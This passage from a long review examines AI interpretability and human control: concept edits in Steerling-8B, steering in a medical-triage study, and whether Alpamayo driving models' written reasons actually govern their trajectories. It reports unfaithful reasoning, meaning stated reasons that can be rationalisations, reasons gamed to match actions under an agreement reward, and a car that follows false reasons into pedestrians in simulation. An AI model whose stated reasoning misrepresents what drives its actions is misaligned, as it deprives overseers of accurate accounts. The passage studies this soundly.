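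The later training stage therefore included four short phases in which the program injected concepts and rewarded the model for activating and expressing them. The scores rose to 1.25 and 1.06. Their harmonic mean, 1.15, is about what the earlier version scored with a description in the prompt. Making a unit readable did not automatically make it a usable control, and it took special training to make it about as useful as a sentence of instructions.

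### What the concepts cost

To measure how the concept module affects performance, Madsen and colleagues trained left-to-right models and diffusion models with and without it, at sizes from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters. The runs behind the fitted curves span a factor of only about 50 in compute, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, although Madsen and colleagues say the study covers three orders of magnitude. Training Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times as many as the largest of those runs.

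They conclude that concepts raise the loss by a small, fixed amount, and that this penalty does not grow with scale. Within the range they tested, the evidence supports the claim that the penalty does not grow. Among left-to-right models, ten times more compute lowered the loss by about 13 percent without concepts and 15 percent with them. Among diffusion models, the figures were 11 and 15 percent. The gap narrows partly because the concept module makes up 89 percent of the smallest model's parameters but only about 4 percent of Steerling-8B's.

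The size of the offset is harder to estimate. The fitted curves imply that, with unlimited compute, models with concepts would have a lower loss than models without them. But Guide Labs thinks the steeper curves are partly due to how much the module raises the loss of the smallest models. A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72.

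The table compares the full-size model with other developers' models from 2023 to early 2025, which used 2 to 16 times more compute. The first column shows the average score on seven benchmarks for the base models, which only continue a text. The second shows the average on six benchmarks after further training to follow instructions.

| Model | Base model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
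| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Guide Labs accurately describes the base model as within about 10 percent of the others on average, since it scores 6 points below their mean of 58. After instruction training, it is 12 points below the others' mean of 45 and 21 points below LLaDA, the only other diffusion model in the table. Some of the gap comes from training rather than from the use of concepts. Steerling-8B was trained on less data, little of it mathematics or code, and Guide Labs found that hiding too many tokens late in training had damaged its general knowledge.

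### Whether the concepts become clearer with scale

Madsen and colleagues also report that models become easier to interpret as they grow. In both left-to-right and diffusion models, all four measures they tracked improved with compute: how well the model detects labelled concepts, how independent the labelled and unlabelled parts are, how much of each logit comes from the concept units, and how well each concept's top tokens match its name.

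Steerling-8B's near-perfect score of 0.002 on the detection measure is weak evidence that detection works, because a detector that ignored the text would score almost as well. Atlas assigns only about eight of the 33,732 concepts to a typical passage, so a detector that gave every concept the same chance, 8 in 33,732, would score about 0.0023. Stronger evidence comes from Guide Labs' February announcement, which reports that when the model is given one passage with a concept and one without, it ranks the passage with the concept higher 96.2 percent of the time.

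The measure of independence between the labelled and unlabelled parts, for which lower is better, fell from 1.91 to 1.55 in the later training stage and then rose to 2.86 after instruction training. The two parts therefore overlap more than before in the version that people would talk to.

### How much of the prediction a person can read

In February, Guide Labs reported that more than 84 percent of the contribution to each token comes from the concept module, so that editing concepts changes the model's real work and not "a side channel". The August figure is 87.6 percent. For each predicted token, this share is

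(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|).

The numerator adds the contributions of the labelled concepts and the unlabelled units. If the labelled concepts contribute 1 to a logit, the unlabelled units 8 and the residual 1, the share is 90 percent, but a person can read only the 10 percent that comes from labelled concepts. A high share therefore means that the residual is small, but the split between labelled and unlabelled units could be almost anything.

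The design gives some reason to expect the unlabelled units to account for much of the model's predictions. They outnumber the labelled units three to one, up to 128 can be active at a token compared with 32 labelled ones, and L_rec trains them to supply everything the labels leave out. Guide Labs also removed the residual from the trained model and found only a small effect on several benchmarks. Removing û and then k̂ in the same way would be more informative, because it would measure how much the model depends on the parts people can read.

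### Whether a trained-in label describes what the unit does

A forum post that shares the announcement's title, *Steerling-8B*, objects to training a model to match concept labels at all. Its author argues that the loss could make the model look interpretable while the concepts it names have no causal effect on its decisions.

Taken literally, the objection fails for any concept with a sizeable contribution, because changing the concept's activation changes the logit by a known amount. The architecture guarantees that this arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that the concept's label is accurate. Madsen and colleagues give an example of leakage in which a unit labelled "sports" also carries information about gender.

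A further problem is that the concepts come after the last of the transformer's 32 layers, when the network has already done most of its processing. If the model is about to write "ambulance", a concept for emergency medicine may be active because that word is coming, and its contribution does not explain why the earlier layers favoured the word. A label that names a subject also describes a reason only weakly. Madsen and colleagues accept part of this, saying that their guarantee covers specific questions about contributions, not the whole computation.

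The exactness also applies only to a single prediction. Once an edit changes one token, the transformer processes a different text, and no formula predicts the rest of the answer. Most practical uses, such as deciding whether a patient needs help, depend on the whole answer.

The company has softened its claim about tracing outputs to training data. In its February announcement, it described tracing an output to the training data that "drove" it. In its August account, it says that the method finds similar passages and does not claim that they influenced the output.

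### Using concept edits to prevent harmful answers

The most favourable test of concept edits is Guide Labs' own *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), which used WildGuard prompts about weapons, self-harm and other dangerous subjects. It suppressed the concepts behind harmful answers and copied the concept activations of the reply "I cannot help with that" onto new prompts. The share of prompts that drew a harmful answer fell from 80 to 29 percent. A LLaMA model fine-tuned on 10,000 corrective examples did less well.

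Refusal is unusually easy to produce with an edit, because the same reply suits every harmful prompt and the edit doesn't need to improve the model's judgement. The post also doesn't report how often the edited model refuses harmless requests.

### Trying to correct missed medical emergencies

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) set language models a harder task, asking them whether each of 400 patient messages contained a hazard and what to do about it. A physician had written 200 of the messages, and 132 of those described hazards such as overdoses, drug interactions and obstetric emergencies. The other 200 were real, anonymised messages from patients in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and 12 contained hazards. Three physicians decided the correct label for each message. A program then searched the models'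 answers for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor" and counted a match as a detected hazard.

Steerling-8B detected 51 of the 144 hazards. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an ordinary language model from Alibaba, detected 65. Basu and colleagues then tried four ways of editing the models' activations, the numbers they compute internally, to recover the missed hazards without losing the ones already detected.

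- In Steerling-8B, they overrode 20 concepts per message, chosen because their activations differed most between detected and missed hazards.
- In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer. This is a second network that re-expresses a layer's numbers as a long list of features, most of which should be zero for any given input. They then set the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average level in detected cases.
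- At Qwen's layer 22, they used activation patching. They averaged the inner numbers over detected hazards and over missed ones, and added a multiple of the difference.
- At layer 23, they added a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers meant to push the output in one direction. They calculated it in the same way as the difference at layer 22, so the last two methods are nearly the same edit.

The table gives the main results. The figures for Steerling-8B cover only the hazards that the physician had written.

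| Edit | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B: chosen concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B: chosen concepts set to a high but normal level | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B: random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: sparse features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

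Editing the chosen concepts reduced Steerling-8B's detections from 47 to 39, a result not significantly different from that of editing random concepts (p = 0.84). The steering vector did best, raising Qwen's detections from 65 to 80, but it left 76 percent of the misses uncorrected. At a strength of 1, patching and the steering vector each caused as many misses as they corrected.

### Problems with the concept test

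The Steerling-8B result is a reason not to assume that readable concepts are useful controls, but it is weaker evidence about concept edits than it first appears, mainly because the model could barely do the triage task. It flagged 35 percent of the hazards and 30 percent of the harmless messages, a difference that could be due to chance. Overriding a concept can correct a model that draws the wrong conclusion from it, but can't make a model able to triage if it wasn't already.

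Much of the apparent effect could be noise, because the study generated the original answers by random sampling. If the answers to all 132 hazards were drawn again with the original 36 percent chance of a detection, about 30 of the 85 misses would become detections and about 30 of the 47 detections would become misses. Setting random concepts to zero corrected 26 misses and lost 29 detections. That edit should have done almost nothing, since half of all concept activations were already below 0.00001. Basu and colleagues turned off random sampling for the last two Qwen edits but report no such step for Steerling-8B. They too attribute the corrections to general disturbance of the model's output.

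The choice of concepts was also questionable. Basu and colleagues selected the 20 concepts whose activation differed most between detected and missed hazards, in either direction, so some could have been more active in the missed cases. Setting all of them to the same value would then push the model both toward and away from detecting a hazard. This may be why the best of the five fixed settings was zero, which suppresses the concepts that were supposed to signal a hazard. The highest setting, 1, was 1.6 times the largest activation observed in the study.

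Basu and colleagues suggest that the edits failed because the concept layer is nearly empty, with 99.92 percent of activations below 0.01. But a message should involve very few of the 33,732 concepts, and the remaining 0.08 percent is still about 27 concepts per message. They also describe the library as medical, but only 8 percent of it is. A more plausible version of their explanation is that the unlabelled units and the residual carried most of what mattered, though the published contribution figures are not enough to establish this.

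The version of the model matters too. Basu and colleagues cite the February release, a base model that Guide Labs had not yet trained to follow instructions, although the test depended on an instruction. That release had been trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, the same number as the model after its special steering training, so the earlier version's poor steering probably doesn't explain the result. But the steering training taught the model to respond to embeddings injected in the transformer's layers, whereas the triage study overrode activations in the concept layer.

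### A probe that finds hazards the model does not report

For the study's best-known result, Basu and colleagues trained linear probes on Qwen's internal activations to tell hazardous messages from harmless ones. The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.2 percent, meaning it would rank a random hazardous message above a random harmless one 98.2 percent of the time. Qwen's answers flagged only 45 percent of the hazardous messages. Basu and colleagues subtract the second figure from the first and call the difference of 53 percentage points a "knowledge-action gap."

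The two numbers measure different things, and both are open to doubt. The physician had written 92 percent of the hazards but only 27 percent of the harmless messages, so a probe could do well by recognising the physician's style. A probe that recognised only this style would score about 83 percent. Probes on Qwen's first layer, where the model has done little processing, scored 96 percent, which suggests that vocabulary or style accounts for much of the probes' accuracy. Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present in the network, not that the network uses it to answer.

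The phrase search understated Qwen's performance because it missed answers such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A broader list of phrases raised the number of hazards Qwen was counted as detecting from 65 to 105, so around half of its supposed misses had recommended action in other words. The search also suited some hazards better than others. The 132 written cases include 21 about privacy and 16 about taking prescriptions as directed, for which an urgent call may not be the natural advice.

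The phrase search also affected the steering vector, because it determined which hazards counted as detected. The difference between the two groups may partly reflect how Qwen words its advice. Basu and colleagues tested the vector on the same cases they used to calculate it, and their results don't include harmless messages that Qwen began to flag. They also didn't steer with the probe's own direction, which overlapped only partly with the vector. They therefore showed only that this particular edit failed to close the gap.

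The sparse autoencoder was trained on too little data. It had 16,384 features and 62,662 training examples, fewer than four per feature, and all the examples came from the 400 messages. On average, 1,455 features were active at each token, which is not very sparse, so changing 20 of them was a small edit. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, and they acknowledge that an autoencoder trained on more text might work better.

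Their most practical suggestion is to use the probe as a monitor rather than to change the model's answers. A hospital could have the probe flag messages that the model had classified as harmless, and a nurse could read them. This would avoid the risk of undoing correct detections, though the probe would first have to be shown to work on messages that all came from the same source.

### Sparse features in a driving planner

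Sparse features gave better results in a self-driving network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a small planner that takes one camera image, the car's recent motion and a route command (left, right or straight). Four transformer blocks combine these into one list of 384 numbers. The planner generates candidate trajectories from that list, scores them and chooses the best. The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on the list, without labels for what the features should mean.

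Features that tended to be active together formed four groups, which matched slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. Assigning each scene to its most active group recovered the route command with 98.3 percent accuracy. The network receives the route command and the car's recent speed as inputs, so this result is less remarkable than it sounds. When the researchers varied the inputs separately, the image alone accounted for 14 percent of the variation in the features, and its combination with the other inputs accounted for another 19 percent.

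The features do respond to the scene, however. Gagvani and colleagues used an image generator to change one thing at a time, such as the colour of a traffic light or the presence of a stop sign, and kept everything else the same. Particular features changed systematically. The researchers also edited features directly, using

z′ = max(0, z + αs),

where z is the feature's value, s its normal scale and α the strength of the edit. As α increased, the trajectory shifted sideways, curved or braked more in a predictable way.

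These edits may have worked when the Qwen edits did not partly because Gagvani and colleagues edited the last list of numbers before the planner generates its trajectories, so no later transformer layers could compensate, whereas Basu and colleagues edited the middle of a 28-layer network. It may also have helped that a trajectory is a much simpler output than a paragraph of medical advice.

Gagvani and colleagues measured whether the trajectory moved as expected, while Basu and colleagues measured whether wrong answers became right. An engineer can strengthen a braking feature to make the car brake more, but she has to know already that it should brake. The driving study came closest to correcting mistakes with an add-on network that uses the features to adjust the planner's scores. This reduced the error in choosing between trajectories by 3.44 percent, more than a similar add-on without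 the features, but nobody read or edited a feature in the process.

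## Commands and written reasoning in driving models

Language offers two further points for human intervention in a driving network. Anyone can give the network a command such as "turn left" as an input, whereas editing a planner's internal features takes an engineer. The network can also generate a written reason before it outputs a trajectory, and people can read or change that reason.

### Telling the network where to turn

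A network that only copies human drivers has trouble at junctions. Two drivers with different destinations may turn opposite ways at the same T-junction, and the camera image doesn't show which way either one wants to go. Suppose half the training examples steer left at −0.1 and half steer right at 0.1. Always steering right gives an average squared error of 0.02, while steering at 0 gives 0.01. Training therefore favours driving straight on, which takes the car off the road.

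Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, added the driver's intention to the training data. As drivers approached a junction, they pressed a button for left, right or straight on, and a fourth command meant "follow the road". The network F then learns from each observation oᵢ, command cᵢ and human action aᵢ by minimising

Σᵢ ℓ(F(oᵢ, cᵢ), aᵢ),

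where ℓ measures the error in steering and acceleration. After training, a passenger or a navigation system supplies the command.

The researchers compared two architectures. The first takes the command as an input alongside the image, but nothing forces the network to use it. The second has a separate output branch for each command, all fed by the same image-processing layers. The command selects which branch drives the car, so the network can't ignore it.

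The networks were trained on two hours of driving in one town of the CARLA simulator, then tested on 50 routes there and 50 in a new town. The table shows how often each network reached its destination in time.

| Information about the route | Training town | New town |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | about 25% |
| Direction of the destination | 24% | 30% |
| Command as an extra input | 78% | 52% |
| Command selects a branch | 88% | 64% |

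The network that received the direction of its destination tended to leave the road to take a shortcut. In tests on a one-fifth-scale truck in a residential area, the branched network missed no turns and needed an average of 0.67 human interventions per run. The version with an extra input missed 11.1 percent of turns and averaged 2.33 interventions.

A passenger can also give a command that the car shouldn't carry out immediately, or at all. A follow-up, *Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation* (2019), therefore separates the command the passenger gives from the one the car should execute.

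A network can have a separate branch for each of four commands, but not for every sentence a passenger might say. Alpamayo 2 Super, a driving model whose weights NVIDIA released in August 2026, takes its route instructions only as text, according to NVIDIA's developer guide. Text allows more varied instructions, but the network can once again ignore them. To counter this, the guide describes an optional setting called classifier-free guidance, which compares the model's output with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference. The setting is off by default and needs two graphics processors with at least 70 gigabytes of memory each.

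### How Alpamayo learns to write reasons

The Alpamayo models are vision-language-action models that write reasons for their driving. NVIDIA described the first reasoning version in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). A language model uses camera images and the car's recent motion to write a short reason, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck". A smaller network, the action decoder, then produces the trajectory for roughly the next six seconds.

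NVIDIA's training labels, which it calls Chains of Causation, link one driving decision to its causes. Labellers choose at most one of seven speed decisions and at most one of eight steering decisions. They then name only what led to the decision, such as a pedestrian or a red light. These causes must be visible in the two seconds before the driver acted, because earlier datasets often cited events that hadn't happened yet. The rules also exclude vague advice such as "be cautious" and irrelevant details such as sunny weather.

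People write or check about a tenth of the labels, and models such as GPT-5 write the rest. The labellers also see the next six seconds of the recording to identify the decision. The labels are therefore informed guesses about the driver's reasons, made after seeing what the driver did.

NVIDIA trains the model in three stages.

1. The language model learns to output trajectories as 128 tokens, which give the acceleration and curvature at 64 moments. The action decoder learns to produce the same trajectories by flow matching, a method that starts from random noise and turns it into a trajectory in a few steps. In the car, only the decoder's trajectory counts.
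2. The model learns to imitate the written reasons and human trajectories in 700,000 labelled video segments.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several reasons and trajectories for the same scene, and training favours those with above-average rewards. One reward is a score from 0 to 5 that another AI model gives the reason. Another is 1 if the trajectory does what the reason states, in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. A third covers the quality of the trajectory, including collisions and jerky motion.

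The system is not strictly end-to-end, because NVIDIA stops the decoder's error from adjusting the language model, which learns to drive from the trajectory tokens instead.

### What the reasons do for planning

NVIDIA compared small, 0.5-billion-parameter versions of the model after the second stage. Each version proposed six trajectories, and the researchers measured the average distance between the best one and the human driver's path. In difficult scenes, the error was 0.994 metres for a model trained only on trajectories and 0.868 metres for one that also wrote reasons. A model that output a plain list of manoeuvres, such as "steer left", had an error of 0.928 metres. Naming the manoeuvres without giving reasons therefore produced about half of the improvement.

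In closed-loop simulations of 75 difficult scenes, the model with written reasoning left the road in 11 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent for the trajectory-only model. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 percent, but the margins of error were 3 and 2 points, so the difference is not evidence of an improvement.

The reinforcement learning stage shows that a model's reasons can improve without agreeing more closely with its actions. The table gives *Alpamayo-R1*'s results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model. Agreement runs from 0 to 1, and the error is the distance between the model's most likely trajectory and the human's.

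| Training | Reason quality (0–5) | Agreement | Error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Also a reward for agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Also a reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding the model only for good reasons made its reasons much more convincing, but the car followed them less often. Rewarding agreement between the reason and the trajectory fixed this, though a model can earn that reward either by changing the trajectory to match the reason or by changing the reason to match the trajectory it would have produced anyway.

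### What a sentence leaves out

A written reason leaves out most of the scene. Alpamayo-R1 uses 160 tokens to represent one camera image, but only about 40 for a reason. For example, "Nudge right due to the stopped truck" omits how far away the truck is and whether half a metre of clearance is enough. A decoder that received only this sentence could not plan a safe path.

The decoder therefore needs another source of information. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that every layer of Alpamayo's decoder can draw on everything the language model has stored, including the images, the car's recent motion and the reason. The images are a side channel around the written reason, much like the bird's-eye-view grid in UniAD, so the trajectory could follow the reason closely or ignore it.

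### Testing whether the car follows its reasons

The simplest test is to check whether the trajectory matches the model's written reason. But a match doesn't establish that the reason caused the trajectory, because both could come from the same image. A stronger test is to change only the reason and see whether the trajectory changes.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) ran both tests on Alpamayo and another driving model, ORION, in CARLA, and the tests ranked the two models in opposite order. ORION's speed agreed with its written intention at least 74 percent of the time for every hazard type and distance. The agreement rate for Alpamayo 1.5, a newer version with more reinforcement learning, sometimes fell below 50 percent.

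When the researchers replaced ORION's written reasoning, however, the meaning of the new text did not matter. They took a text that ORION had generated while braking and inserted it at every step of a drive on an empty road, which shortened the predicted trajectory in 81.9 percent of steps. Shuffling the words into nonsense shortened it in 81.4 percent of steps, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it in 90.4 percent.

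Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of inserted reasons. On an empty road, an inserted reason describing a car ahead made the model drive 20 metres less over six seconds than it otherwise would have. On another route, the model reported nonexistent obstacles, such as speed bumps and animals, and got stuck in all four trials. Inserting a reason to accelerate overrode these errors, and the model finished the route every time.

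The same override can be dangerous, because a model that follows its reasons will also follow wrong ones, including those it writes itself. Nguyen and colleagues put a real obstacle on the road and kept inserting a reason stating that the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four, though it had always stopped without the false reason. It still stopped for a car blocking the lane, so the false reason prevailed only when the obstacle was less conspicuous.

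These effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real camera images, so the model may have relied less on CARLA's simulated images and more on the words. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* by testing Alpamayo on real recordings. They edited the written reasons in four models and measured how far the trajectory moved on average. Rewording a reason without changing its meaning can also shift the trajectory slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. The last column shows the shift when they blanked out the cameras instead.

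| Model | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 0.04 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 0.11 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 0.10 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 0.60 m | 3.28 m |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded strongly to both changes of meaning, but they moved its trajectory at most a fifth as far as removing the cameras did.

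Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasons are weakly coupled to the driving. That is fair when the effect of changing the reasons is compared with the effect of removing vision, but this is a harsh comparison. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory by about 2.1 metres, which could matter a great deal next to a cyclist. The first column is better evidence for their conclusion. Deleting the reason moved the trajectory hardly more than rewording it did, which suggests that Alpamayo 1.5's own reasons usually add little to what the decoder already gets from the images.

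Alpamayo 1.5 may respond to meaning more than Alpamayo-R1 does because it was trained with reinforcement learning and the released version of R1 wasn't. But 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward for agreement.

In a contrary result, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasons in *CausalDriveBench*, and its trajectory didn't change at all. However, they tried this on only one scene, where the car may have had few alternatives. Across 13 models, they also found almost no correlation (r = −0.1) between how well a model answered questions about what causes a car to act and how accurately it predicted trajectories. This shows that a model can be good at one without being good at the other, but not whether a particular model's trajectory depends on its reasons.

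### When the reason and the path disagree

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models turned in the direction given in their written reasoning. AutoVLA ended up on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. Alpamayo 1.5 did so in only 71 of 155, no better than chance.

The Alpamayo result may be partly due to measuring direction by where the trajectory ended. Many of Alpamayo's reasons describe a nudge around an obstacle, which NVIDIA defines as a temporary move. If a car moves left around a truck and returns to the middle of its lane, its path has matched its stated reason, but the endpoint wouldn't show the move. On a road that bends right, the endpoint could even be to the right. Measuring the car's position relative to its lane as it passes the obstacle would be a fairer test.

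Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers edited images to remove the object that a model had named as its reason, then had the model write a new reason and trajectory. The new reasons never mentioned the missing object, which is good evidence that they respond to the scene. But the trajectory didn't always change with the reason. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 changed its reason from nudging right to nudging left while its trajectory stayed about the same.

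### Reasons written before and after the action

A model's written reason can influence the trajectory only if the model writes it first, although a reason written afterwards may still describe the cause correctly. Writing the reason first doesn't guarantee that it has an influence. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, warns that some produce the text and the trajectory from shared visual features, with no explicit link from one to the other. The text can then be a plausible rationalisation.

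Researchers learn nothing from editing a reason generated after the trajectory, because the edit can't change the trajectory. They can still test the reason by editing the scene. If the reason given for braking is a pedestrian, they can remove the pedestrian and see whether the car still brakes. Generating the reason afterwards also lets the car act without waiting for it.

Less is known about Tesla's system. Elluswamy compared the network's readable outputs to reasoning traces, but this doesn't show that the car's actions depend on those outputs. Teslarati's account of his post on end-to-end training describes other tools for inspecting the network, such as rapid 3D reconstructions of the scene, and doesn't mention written reasons. Nguyen, Manalu and their colleagues could test Alpamayo because NVIDIA publishes its weights. Tesla doesn't publish its own, so outsiders can't run the same experiments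 on its cars.

### The cost in time

On a fast NVIDIA graphics processor, Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to produce a trajectory when it writes an explanation, and 29 when it doesn't. Writing the 40-token explanation takes the extra 70 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about a metre. At that rate, a 200-token explanation would take 350 milliseconds, or almost five metres of travel. NVIDIA gives 100 milliseconds as the typical limit for real-time driving, so the model has no time for a longer explanation.

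*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, 2026) uses explicit rules and a conventional planner, rather than a vision-language model, as the backup for a driving network, partly because vision-language models may respond slowly and hallucinate.

Nguyen and colleagues note that Alpamayo's reasons can alternate between turning left and turning right from one step to the next. A passenger could not read and correct them at that speed, so overriding them is more realistic for engineers who replay recorded drives.

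Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, compared with 10 billion for Alpamayo 1.5. It accepts up to seven cameras and can also output a short list of intended manoeuvres. Its trajectories are barely more accurate in difficult recorded scenes, where its error is 0.911 metres and Alpamayo 1.5's is 0.916. Its reasons score 0.433 on NVIDIA's benchmark, compared with 0.414 for Alpamayo 1.5 and 0.502 for GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model.

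NVIDIA promises "inspectable decisions" in its release announcement, and the developer guide suggests using the model's written reasons to find out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. This works only if the trajectory depends on the written reason, but the guide reports no measure of that dependence, or even of how often the two agree.

Most cars will not run the full model. At a Japanese industry summit in September 2026, NVIDIA's Matt Cragun described compressing it to about 2 billion parameters for use in vehicles, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (2026). *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* points out that a faster model can keep the driving improvements from training on reasons but lose the link between reasons and actions. Engineers would therefore have to repeat the editing tests on the compressed model.

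## Human takeovers as training data for robots

People can correct a robot's neural network without understanding its internal computations, because they only have to know what the robot should have done. If the robot is about to drop a cup, an operator can take control, finish the movement and add the recording to the training data, which changes what the network learns to do.

### Why copied behaviour drifts

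The simplest way to teach a robot is to have it imitate recordings of a person, as PilotNet did with steering. But the recordings mostly show situations that a competent person gets into. A small mistake puts the robot in a situation that isn't in the recordings, so it is more likely to make another mistake, and the errors compound.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage from earlier work by two of them. Suppose a task takes T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the network differs from the teacher in a fraction ε of the situations the teacher meets. Then

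J_network ≤ J_teacher + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost. T appears twice because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can spoil up to T steps after it. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the extra cost can be as high as 100. That is already the highest cost possible, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Actual error is usually lower, but it can grow in the same way. Suppose a car has a 1 percent chance of leaving its lane at each step and never returns. It spends an average of about half a step outside the lane over 10 steps, and about 37 steps over 100. A drive ten times as long therefore has about 70 times as much time outside the lane.

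### DAgger: labelling the situations the robot reaches

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm that collects the teacher's advice in the situations where the robot needs it.

1. The teacher performs the task, and the network learns to copy the recordings.
2. The network controls the robot, and a program records the situations it reaches.
3. The teacher labels each of these situations with the action they would have taken.
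4. The program adds the new labels to all the earlier data, retrains the network and returns to step 2.

After several rounds, the designers keep the version that does best in validation. They can also let the teacher control some steps in early rounds, because a poorly trained network gets into situations that a better one would never reach.

The bound for DAgger is

J_network ≤ J_teacher + uTε + a constant.

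Here ε is the error rate in the situations the robot itself reaches during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher acts correctly from then on. With T = 100, ε = 0.01 and u = 1, the extra cost is at most 1 plus the constant. If recovering from a mistake takes five steps, the limit rises to 5 plus the constant. If a mistake can't be undone, as when a car drives off a cliff, u can be as large as 100 and the guarantee is no better than before.

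The bound also requires that a single network can copy the teacher well across all the situations gathered in training, and that the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT. The version above assumes unlimited recordings in each round and a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards from a single lowest point. Deep networks generally don't have such a loss, so for them the bound is a reason to expect improvement but doesn't guarantee it.

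### Letting the person decide when to take over

DAgger's third step is hard for people. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people steer by feeling how the car responds, so their labels get worse when their steering has no effect. If control switches back and forth between person and network, the car seems to lag and people overcorrect. Wu, Shentu and colleagues (2025) note in *RoboCopilot* that labelling a recording afterwards is even harder when the robot has two jointed arms.

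In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the network drives until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes full control, brings the car back to safety and returns control to the network. Only the person's actions during these recoveries enter the training data. Ross and colleagues' proof doesn't directly cover this version, because it assumes the teacher labels every situation the robot reaches.

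Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a road with parked cars about every 30 metres. The network received measurements such as the car's speed and its distance from the lane edges, not camera images. It first learned from 10,000 human actions, then from about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In tests on a real car with simulated obstacles, the car collided once and left the road six times after plain imitation training. It did each once with DAgger and neither with HG-DAgger. Each network drove only about a kilometre, and Kelly and colleagues treat the result as a reason for more testing.

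The takeovers also showed where the network was unreliable. Kelly and colleagues trained several copies of it and measured how much their outputs disagreed when people took over. They used the average disagreement in the last quarter of takeovers as a threshold. In simulation, the network collided 12 times as often when it started in situations where disagreement was above the threshold as when it started in situations where disagreement was below it.

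Wu and colleagues compared corrections with an equal number of ordinary demonstrations on a two-armed robot. In an industrial picking task with 36 training recordings, the network completed 66.7 percent of the task after learning only from demonstrations and 77.7 percent when 24 of the recordings contained corrections. In a part-moving task with 20 recordings, it completed 58.3 percent with demonstrations alone and 91.7 percent when some recordings contained corrections. The recordings with corrections also took less human work because the robot did part of each one itself.

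### RECAP: takeovers combined with the robot's own attempts

A robot trained only to imitate human takeovers learns nothing from the hours when nobody intervenes. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network for controlling robots, from the company Physical Intelligence, that learns from those hours too. Like Alpamayo, it is a vision-language-action model that writes text before it acts, in this case a short subtask such as "pick up the coffee cup". It is trained with RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies).

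The network first trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, then on demonstrations of the task it will specialise in. Next, the robot attempts that task. An operator watches some of the attempts and can take over, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure.

A second network, the value function, learns from these labels to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. Each step counts as −1, and a failure adds a large penalty. Before scaling, a value of −600 therefore means that the robot should succeed in about 600 more steps. The advantage of an action measures how much better things went than expected:

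A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(after N steps) − V(now).

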